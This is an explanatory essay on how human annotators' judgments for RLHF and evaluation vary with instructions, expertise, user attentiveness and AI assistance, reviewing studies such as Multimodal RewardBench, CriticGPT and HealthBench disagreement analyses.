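*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) had experts judge chatbot answers about images. In early trials, all three experts agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Some marked answers down over details nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. It was also unclear how to judge "this is a photo of a person" as a response to a request for a detailed description, since it lacks detail but contains no mistake.

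The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on "major errors and omissions". Experts were to ignore ambiguous details but count a serious omission as a fault even if everything in the answer was true. Unanimous agreement among the three experts rose to 75%, which means that agreement between any two of them rose from 74% to 83%. In comparisons of two answers, the experts avoided disagreement 75% of the time, up from 63%.

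The new instructions probably explain much of the higher agreement, but the paper compares results before and after the change across a series of trials. It describes no random assignment to old and new instructions, so practice or easier examples could have contributed. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the judgments became more valid. Telling people to take omissions into account probably did make the judgments more valid, because a useless description no longer passes as correct. Telling them to ignore minor errors removes pointless disputes, but training on such judgments would do little to teach a model to get small details right.

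### Judging the result or the decision

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of steering annotators. A reward model depends on an assumption about how people turn their values into choices. Researchers normally look for an assumption that fits people better, but this team tried to get people to choose in the way the assumption predicts.

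Participants watched short clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move on an ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. It gained 1 point for a coin and lost 1 for a roadblock. Reaching the destination earned it 50 points, while hitting a sheep lost it 50 and ended the trip. Participants learned all these values, then compared pairs of clips that were mostly three moves long.

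One way to compare two clips is by partial return, which is the total reward collected during the clip:

$$\text{partial return} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

Another is by regret, which measures how much the decisions in the clip reduced the best total the vehicle could still achieve. If chance plays no part in where the vehicle goes,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

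where $V^*$ is the most reward that the vehicle could collect from a given position onwards. Either quantity can serve as the hidden score in the Bradley–Terry formula, with a minus sign for regret because less is better.

The paper illustrates the difference with two paths, one that collects more reward and another that shows better driving. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. On the first path, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the third, for a partial return of −2. On the second, it drives three moves towards the destination and is two moves away when the clip ends, for a partial return of −3. Someone judging by partial return should prefer the coin path with a probability of 73%.

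Judging by regret reverses the preference. From the start, the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. The second path can still reach that total, so its regret is 0. The first path leaves the vehicle eight moves away, where it can still earn 42, so its total is at most 40 and its regret is 5. Someone judging by regret should prefer the second path with over 99% probability.

This becomes a problem when people judge in one way and the algorithm is designed for the other. If people reject the coin path because it goes the wrong way, an algorithm based on partial return has to fit their choice using only the rewards inside the clip, and it may assign coins a negative reward.

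### Showing numbers, training people and changing the question

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one method of judging, each with a control group. In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. In the second, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it before they began. In the third, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

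The researchers checked whether the labels fitted the intended method better than the control group's labels did. They then learned a reward function from each set of labels, found the best way to drive under that function, and scored that driving with the true rewards.

| Intervention | Intended method | Did the labels fit better? | Did the learned reward function improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
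| Numbers on screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the numbers worked, but it isn't practical because calculating them requires the true rewards, and a developer who knew those wouldn't need the annotators.

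Training people to use partial return made their labels fit it better but produced worse driving, probably because even labels that match this assumption almost perfectly can lack information the algorithm needs. If both clips have three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises both totals by 6 and leaves the difference unchanged. The labels then can't show whether a move loses a point or earns one, and a vehicle that earned a point per move would do best to drive around forever. Only pairs in which one clip ends early can show which is true, and 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind.

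To test whether training carries over to another game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people in the delivery game and then had them judge clips from one in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Training in partial return still changed the labels, but training in regret didn't. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than those trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because people tend to judge by regret anyway. The untrained control group's labels fitted regret better than the labels of people trained in partial return fitted partial return. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

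The learned reward function improved in the new game even though the labels fitted regret no better. This is odd, and chance is a plausible explanation. Except in the experiment with numbers on screen, each group had only nine or ten people, and the researchers compared the learned reward functions by looking at graphs, without a significance test. Their tests of the labels compared individual choices, so one unusual participant could have considerably influenced a result.

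Changing the question is easy, but the effect is hard to predict. In a further experiment, the grid contained tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. The only significant change in their judgments was towards regret, a measure that excludes luck.

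Partial return and regret give the same preference when annotators judge single, complete answers, as they do in most chatbot training. The difference between them matters more for AI agents that take many steps, if annotators see only part of the work. For example, one half-finished program might pass more tests than another but have a design that will have to be replaced. An annotator asked which program has "better immediate outcomes" may choose that one, while an annotator asked about "better decision-making" may choose the other.

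### Whose preferences does the system learn?

If developers train annotators and reword questions until the labels look right, the system may learn the developers' preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Their experiment could test this because every participant had learned the same point values, which the researchers could compare with the learned reward function. Nobody has such a list for what people want from a chatbot, so developers might not be able to tell an instruction that changes people's values from one that only clarifies the question, since both could produce the same labels.

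The objection is therefore strongest when instructions tell annotators what to care about. "Ignore minor errors" sets a standard that some annotators would reject, whereas "Judge the driving, and ignore luck" mostly explains the question. Developers may have good reasons to set standards. They may, for instance, require medical answers to be accurate even if people prefer reassuring ones. But they shouldn't then present the results as what people prefer.

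No screen is neutral, so leaving annotators alone doesn't solve the problem. The five layouts for labelling tweets were all reasonable, but annotators using them labelled different amounts of hate speech. A vague question also leaves each annotator to decide what it means. A better safeguard is to give some randomly chosen annotators a different wording and see whether the conclusions change. Developers can also ask people who never saw the instructions to judge the trained system.

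Annotators can also change their judgments because they know they are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play. WashU Arts & Sciences describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each and reports that these participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained the AI.

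Treiman and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume that behaviour used for training is unbiased. When people act differently because they know they are training an AI, whether that is a distortion depends on the system's purpose. A developer who wants to predict how people bargain should worry about it, but one who wants an AI to bargain fairly may get better guidance from people who know they are teaching it. The same difference could arise between a paid annotator, who knows what the labels are for, and a chatbot user who clicks a thumbs-up without thinking about training.

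## Who gives the feedback: crowd workers, experts and users

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and the answer is well written but gives the wrong dose. A pharmacist working as an annotator will probably notice the error. But the pharmacist may never have graded chatbot answers before, may not know whether the developer counts a missing warning as a serious fault, and may be rushing through forty answers. The parent can't tell whether the dose is right but has the strongest reason to read the answer carefully.

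Calling someone an expert annotator can therefore mean at least four things, and each reduces a different kind of error:

| Part of expertise | Error it mainly reduces | Who often has it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Believing a confident mistake | Pharmacists, lawyers, engineers |
| Skill at judging | Marking the same fault differently on different days, or rewarding polish | Editors, examiners |
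| Familiarity with the guidelines | Answering a different question from the one the developer meant | Trained annotators, the developers themselves |
| A stake in the result | Skimming and careless clicking | Users |

Subject knowledge matters most for errors that most annotators share. If most laypeople can't tell that a drug dose is wrong, hiring more of them won't help. A stake in the result makes people more careful but can also bias them, as when a novelist judges reviews of her own book.

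### Translators noticed what crowd workers missed

Machine translation provides some of the clearest evidence that the choice of annotators can change a conclusion. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same translations on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The texts came from the 2020 WMT competition, and human translators wrote some of the translations.

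For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, on average 0.34 points above the eight machine translations. The crowd workers' average gap was only 0.05 points, and they ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh. For English to German, linguists had paraphrased one of the human translations to move it away from the original wording. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, while crowd workers ranked two machine translations above it. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check against the source.

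The crowd gave one rating per sentence and the professionals gave three, so the crowd's averages were noisier. But noise would mostly change the order of systems of similar quality, and wouldn't consistently shrink the gap between human and machine translations. Six other professionals marked individual errors in the translations, and their ranking closely matched that of the professionals who gave ratings. Both groups of professionals were translators and may share the same tastes, but most of the serious errors marked were mistranslations, which are hard to attribute to taste.

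The paper also contrasts the professionals' judgments with WMT's official results, which it attributes to crowd workers. That comparison is less useful because researchers and translators produced the official English–German scores, and the official Chinese–English raters compared each output with a human reference instead of the Chinese source.

Crowd workers were lenient with other texts too. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier study of eleven languages in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. The researchers thought that people without training in translation don't notice the subtle differences that make one version more suitable than another.

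### When experts need no special knowledge

An expert's advantage as an annotator sometimes has little to do with knowledge of the subject. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied datasets that record whether a piece of text is consistent with its source. According to one source, Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labeled inconsistent with that source, an error that any careful reader could correct.

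Language models relabelled 640 examples, and two of the paper's authors independently reviewed the 222 on which the models disagreed with the original label. The two authors' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.49, and it rose to 0.85 after they discussed their differences. Crowd workers with minimal qualifications labelled 400 examples and had a kappa of only 0.07. The 0.85 isn't comparable with this figure, because the crowd workers had no chance to discuss their labels. The authors presumably agreed more than the crowd workers because they knew the guidelines and cared about the result.

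The corrections changed 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and reordered the nine models tested. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and DeBERTa, a smaller model, fell from second to eighth. The size of this change calls for some caution because the review covered only labels that the language models disagreed with, so every correction moved the label towards the language models' answer. Mistakes that the language models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. DeBERTa had also learned from the original kind of label, so it may have learned some of the errors.

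### Professionals disagree too

Expert graders still disagree with each other. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, a test of AI on office work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation, such as legal briefs or engineering designs. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers scored each pair of graders 1 for the same verdict, 0.5 if only one called a tie, and 0 for opposite winners. The average was 70.8%, compared with 50% if graders had picked winners by coin toss. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a human professional's.

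Doctors show a similar pattern. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench includes about 61,000 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Nearly all the cases had two graders, and because the doctors said the criterion was met 77% of the time, they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is just under 0.4.

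Replacing the strictest or most lenient doctors would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven unusual doctors reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Individual doctors may still hold lasting views about particular cases, but no doctor graded the same case twice, so there is no way to tell those views from slips.

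Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain but the conversation was clear, the figure was 13.4%, so medical uncertainty alone does not seem to increase disagreement. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend adding the missing information to the test conversations. This would make a benchmark more reliable, but real patients also leave things out, and a chatbot has to learn how to respond when they do.

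Some disagreements among doctors are about the grading guidelines. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups of physicians grade the same Chinese medical answers. They often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but only implied something important, such as when to seek emergency care. Medical training doesn't settle whether an implied warning should count, so the developer has to decide and state it in the guidelines.

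### Experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons

MultiPref, a dataset from 2024, allows a more direct comparison of annotators. Two crowd workers and two experts screened for knowledge of the subject judged each of its 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed the labels and found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, including cases where one named a winner and the other called a tie.

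With only two people in each group, half of the expert "majorities" depend on a rule for breaking ties. Jha avoided the problem by looking at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these, and the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2%, which is about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the whole dataset. Treating every split as a tie also produced opposite winners on 2.5%, while favouring the first answer in a split produced them on 29.8%. Any figure for how often experts overrule the crowd therefore depends heavily on how the researcher handles splits.

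Differences of about this size could arise even if experts and crowd workers were interchangeable, although Jha attributes them to hiring one group instead of the other. Suppose each of the four annotators has a two-thirds chance of giving the most popular label and a one-sixth chance of giving each of the other two. Two annotators will then agree half the time, as the experts did. Both groups will be unanimous on 25% of comparisons (the actual figure was 27.6%), and their labels will differ on 20% of those (actually 23.6%). If the most popular label is always a winner rather than a tie, the groups will name opposite winners on about 10% of them (actually 9.2%).

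This is a crude model, but two annotators per group are too few to rule it out. With labels from four experts per comparison, researchers could check whether one pair of experts differs more from the crowd than from another pair of experts.

Some better evidence that the groups differ comes from the six models' win rates, which changed by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points when crowd workers replaced experts. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically shift the rates by about one point.

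### Why the leaderboard stayed the same

Despite this disagreement, experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order. Jha found the same thing in another dataset, MT-Bench. The benchmark's creators and recruited experts picked opposite winners in 8.5% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous within itself.

Crowd workers can disagree with experts on many individual comparisons and still rank two chatbots the same way, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose experts prefer one chatbot to another in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowd workers reverse 90 of those 1,000 verdicts, 45 in each direction. The first chatbot still wins by 600 to 400.

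The identical rankings also depended on luck and on how far apart the models were. The best model led the next by 11.1 points, but one pair was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of changing places. Jha estimates a 28% chance that switching annotators would change the order of six such models. The chance rises to 86% with ten models spread over the same range, and a change is almost certain with twenty. Public leaderboards often list far more than six models, so their exact order may well depend on who judged them.

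Training is more sensitive to individual labels than a leaderboard is. A leaderboard needs only an average for each model, but a reward model has to learn which features make one answer better than another. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 comparisons concern drug doses, and crowd workers get all 30 wrong because they trust the more confident answer. The chatbots' win rates would change by at most three percentage points. But a reward model trained on the crowd's labels may learn to score confident answers about drug doses higher, and training will then push the chatbot towards giving them.

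Jha warns that this puts reward-model training at risk but didn't test it. The warning is convincing if the reversals follow a pattern, as they do in the drug example. If they are scattered, a reward model can average them out across similar comparisons, much as a leaderboard does. A developer deciding whether to hire experts therefore needs to know where experts and crowd workers disagree, not just how often.

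Jha tested another use of individual labels, checking whether an AI judge agrees with people. Three AI judges all agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown, but a developer who advertises an AI judge's "agreement with humans" should specify whether those humans were crowd workers or experts.

### Users know what they wanted

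A chatbot's users know why they asked, which gives them an advantage over any hired annotator. Someone who wants a birthday message for a difficult aunt is the best person to choose between two drafts. The advantage is smaller for factual questions, because people often ask them when they don't know the answer, so they may approve of a wrong one, such as an incorrect painkiller dose.

Developers also can't see how much effort a user put in, or what the user was reacting to, as the eBay ratings showed. They can't easily mix in test questions with known answers or ask users to repeat a judgment.

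Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate users' effort from their choices. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li suggest generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. In their model,

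$$P(\text{user chooses the stronger model's answer}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would choose it, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-tossing to 1 for full attention. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 will choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 will do so about 27 times. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until the two sets of estimates settle. The developer then discards the least attentive users' labels.

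Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the choice when a user was attentive, and a coin toss decided it otherwise. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the labels with DPO and measured how often its answers beat those the model gave before this training. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the win rate in all four main tests, by 1 to 6 percentage points.

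The difference between the two answering models mattered:

| How often an attentive user prefers the stronger model | Win rate, all users (%) | Win rate, after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58 | 64 |
| 74% | 60 | 64 |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59 | 59 |

Selecting users by their true attentiveness, which a real developer couldn't observe, gave a 67% win rate in all three cases. The method therefore recovered roughly half or more of the possible gain when the models differed, and none when they were the same. Discarding too many users also lowered the win rate, because it left less training data.

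The simulation can't show whether the method would work on real people, because its users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, differing in effort but not in taste. Suppose a real user likes short answers and, after careful reading, prefers the weaker model's reply half the time. The algorithm will estimate this person's attentiveness as zero and discard their labels. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, and they suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when it isn't. That could help if people who ask about similar things want similar answers, but it won't distinguish a programmer who likes long explanations from one who doesn't. Applied carelessly, the filter would remove unusual preferences along with careless clicks, and the trained chatbot would seem to please users partly because the developer had excluded dissatisfied users from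 the count.

### What the annotator is there to do

Whether an unusual label is a mistake depends partly on why the developer asked for labels. The philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

Annotators can be an **extension** of the designers, who would label everything themselves if they had time. They can supply **evidence** about something the designers don't know, which may be a fact or what people in some community think. Or they can have **authority**, like members of a small legislature whose decision counts because of whom they represent. The same dissenting label means something different in each role:

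| Role | Whom to choose | What a dissenting label is |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | An error, if the designers reject it |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | An error if the facts contradict it, even if most annotators agree with it |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Information about how common the view is |
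| Authority | A random or representative group | A vote for the losing side |

Suppose nine of ten annotators see nothing wrong with a chatbot quoting a swear word from a song, and one finds it offensive. A developer who wants annotators to apply company policy can check the policy and overrule the tenth, but a developer who wants to know what the public finds offensive should record that one person in ten objected. Now suppose nine laypeople accept the wrong painkiller dose and a pharmacist rejects it. A majority vote would discard the pharmacist's label, which is the only correct one.

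The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used agreement with their own labels to help choose annotators. Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne classifies the annotators' role as extension in the first project and evidence in the second. Agreement coefficients are a sensible check on the first project's labels but a poor one when the aim is to measure a range of opinion.

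Developers run into problems when they give annotators incompatible roles. If they say that a chatbot reflects public opinion but dismiss annotators who disagree with them, they will present their own opinion as the public's. Coyne adds that this can make the developers seem less responsible for the chatbot's behaviour than they are. Vague instructions also leave annotators to guess their role, which Coyne suggests partly explains why they agree so little. That is plausible, but the HealthBench doctors had specific criteria and still disagreed often.

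Coyne recommends collecting feedback on different qualities separately. Designers could decide style, specialists could check facts, and a representative group could decide how a chatbot should handle political controversy. Choosing who decides what is itself a value judgment, and someone still has to combine the results, as Coyne acknowledges. A group with the authority to make such political decisions is also hard to form in practice. Crowdworkers are not a random sample of the public, and paying them doesn't make them its representatives. They could have some authority only if developers selected them fairly and agreed to accept their decisions.

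### From crowd work to specialist work

By 2026, AI companies were paying large numbers of professionals to supply training data. 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) reports that thousands of workers wrote and rated answers for earlier chatbots, which learned to sound clever but remained unreliable. Companies then began paying professionals to write detailed standards for work that no program can check, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement.

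The article follows a woman it calls Katya, who lost her content marketing work to AI and then joined a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. She and several hundred others wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for judging an answer. Each task took hours, and other workers checked the results. Nobody told her whose AI she was training or why. The project stopped two days after she started and never resumed. Her next job was to assess chatbot conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising English. The offer arrived on a Sunday, 45 minutes before the training session, and she worked until she had to sleep.

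Other reporting also describes professionals doing this work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who annotate in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes a reporter who had worked for Meta. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI. The size of this workforce is much less certain. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, but it sells their work and has an interest in reporting a large number.

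A professional background is only part of what makes a good annotator. Katya knew how to write, but she had 45 minutes' notice of her second project and a strong financial reason to keep working when tired. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report on US data workers from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, includes unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among its headings. Even a pharmacist may miss a wrong dose when working under those conditions.

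## How AI assistance changes human judgments

Annotators can't reliably grade work they can't check, and AI systems now produce a lot of it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the physicians worked individually, without specialist teams.

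The physicians were making their own diagnoses rather than judging the system's. A doctor who didn't think of a rare disease may recognise it once someone names it. But a doctor may also accept a wrong diagnosis that sounds plausible, so physicians' low scores at diagnosis are a reason to worry about how well they would judge the system's diagnoses unaided.

Developers can use AI to assist annotation in several ways. Suppose a chatbot recommends too much painkiller for a small child. A second model could write a critique, such as "This dose is above the maximum for the child's age", which the annotator checks before judging the answer. The interface could instead show a suggested label, "inaccurate", for the annotator to confirm or change. With routing, the AI would judge every answer and give a confidence score, and the developer would accept the high-confidence judgments and send the rest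 to people.

### Critiques that point to possible faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked annotators to list every fault they could find in a summary of a long text. In half the conditions, annotators also saw up to eight critiques written by language models far weaker than today's. They could click on a critique to copy it into their list, then edit it.

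Annotators with AI assistance listed about 50% more faults. They found faults in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without assistance, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Annotators edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, so they might have been accepting whatever the model offered. To check, the researchers had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. Annotators found it 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from assisted annotators valid, compared with 73% from unassisted annotators, so the assistance helped annotators find more real flaws.

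McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them, so that there were known faults for a critique to find. They trained a model, CriticGPT, with RLHF on contractors' ratings of critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

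Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than those of unaided contractors. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they covered no more of these problems but contained fewer imaginary bugs. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

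The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference overstates how much the critiques helped people see problems, because the critic also selected which answers they reviewed. It could have raised the figure just by selecting answers that were more likely to have problems.

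OpenAI didn't test whether training a chatbot on the assisted judgments would improve it. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better system, but warned that critics might introduce new, consistent biases. If a critic wrongly flags an unusual but correct way of writing a program, every annotator who uses it will see the same criticism, and their mistakes will no longer cancel out.

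### Suggested labels move people towards the AI

A suggested label gives the annotator much less to check than a critique does. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators that measured the effect of suggested labels. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. They could apply any number of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal", to each excerpt. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

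Some annotators worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form. The majority vote of annotators working alone matched 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81% to 87% for those who saw suggestions, depending on the format.

Majority voting makes the effect of an AI suggestion look larger than the change in any one annotator's behaviour. Suppose each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of applying a label. At least three of them will then apply it 41% of the time. If an AI suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 70%, a majority will apply the label 84% of the time.

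The labels may not have become worse, because people can easily overlook one of 20 possible labels and a suggestion may remind them of it. Annotators generally found the suggestions helpful, felt more confident, and failed simple test questions no more often than the control group. But they took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for people working alone, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the increase.

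The suggestions had a clearer effect on GPT-4's apparent accuracy, measured by F1 score, which is 1 when a model applies every correct label and no incorrect ones. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A Llama model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A developer who uses assisted labels as the answer key is therefore partly comparing the AI with itself, and needs a separate set of unassisted labels for evaluation.

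The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. People working alone applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19. A health department could conclude from the second set of labels that statistics were a common reason for getting vaccinated.

Agreement coefficients wouldn't reveal the problem, because annotators who accept the same suggestion look more reliable than those who think for themselves. The five annotators unanimously confirmed only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but 38% when the form already highlighted them. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists, or people who know the community, might resist the suggestions better than crowd workers did.

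### Judging first and seeing the analysis afterwards

Delaying the AI's help is one way to limit this anchoring. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that send messages on a user's behalf and may reveal too much. They collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of possible messages or other actions.

Suppose an agent has to reschedule a meeting, and one of its two drafts mentions that the user is seeing a heart specialist. The annotator reads both drafts, marks whether each one leaks private information or omits something relevant, chooses the better draft and writes an explanation. The screen shows an AI analysis only after the annotator submits all this. The analysis lists the information in each draft and shows which details appear in only one, such as the heart specialist. It doesn't include a verdict on whether mentioning the specialist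 is a leak. The annotator can then revise the labels, the choice and the explanation.

Having annotators judge before they see the AI's analysis protects their first judgment from its influence and still lets them correct an oversight. An annotator who missed a relevant detail can change their answer, and one who noticed it and thought it harmless has no AI verdict to defer to. A developer who keeps both answers can also count how often the analysis changed people's minds, and in which direction.

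The revised judgment is less protected from the summary's influence. Listing the heart specialist as a difference draws attention to it, even if the summary doesn't call it a leak. People may also read less carefully the first time if they know a summary is coming, and they may be reluctant to abandon an explanation they have just written.

AI had also filtered the data before any annotator saw it. The researchers kept a pair only if three AI judges all agreed that at least one of the two messages leaked something. Leaks that AI models tend to miss are therefore probably rare in the dataset, and changing the order of steps in the annotation interface cannot restore them.

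Annotators agreed fairly well about which message was better (a kappa of 0.61) and which messages leaked information (0.56), but hardly at all about omissions (0.12). The last figure is low partly because of the kappa paradox, since they marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting anything. They also hadn't seen the emails, calendars and other records that the agent had read. If both drafts left out the new meeting time, an annotator might miss the omission even with the AI's comparison of the drafts.

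### Sending the uncertain items to people

Routing avoids anchoring if people judge their items without seeing the AI's verdict. Routing works only if developers can identify the items that people judge better than the AI does. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers. Carefully chosen annotators had already established whether each sentence was accurate.

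The AI checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. They sent people the 280 sentences, about one in seven, with a confidence of 62% or lower, meaning that at most 31 of the 50 runs agreed.

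| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences (%) | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7 | 60.5 |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6 | 71.3 |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3 | 71.3 |

People did worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences that were difficult for it, so routing sentences between the two beat either alone. The measured gain is probably slightly too high because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

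The method depends on the AI being less accurate when it is less confident. If the AI were confident in its mistakes, the developer would accept them without human review.

Developers may also want to know whether an AI can take over a whole task. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one human label per item with the AI's and measuring agreement again. By default, the AI passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. Across 201 combinations of models and datasets, models passed 35.3% of the time, or 47.3% with the best prompt for each model. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

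Passing the test shows that an AI agrees with the annotators, not that it is right. An AI that favors long answers, as they do, could pass easily. It would also have an unfair advantage if the annotators had seen its suggestions, as they had in the vaccination experiment.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI output could help people judge the uncertain sentences. This was a hard test because the AI was less accurate on these sentences than the people were. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the AI's output, and a control group saw none of it.

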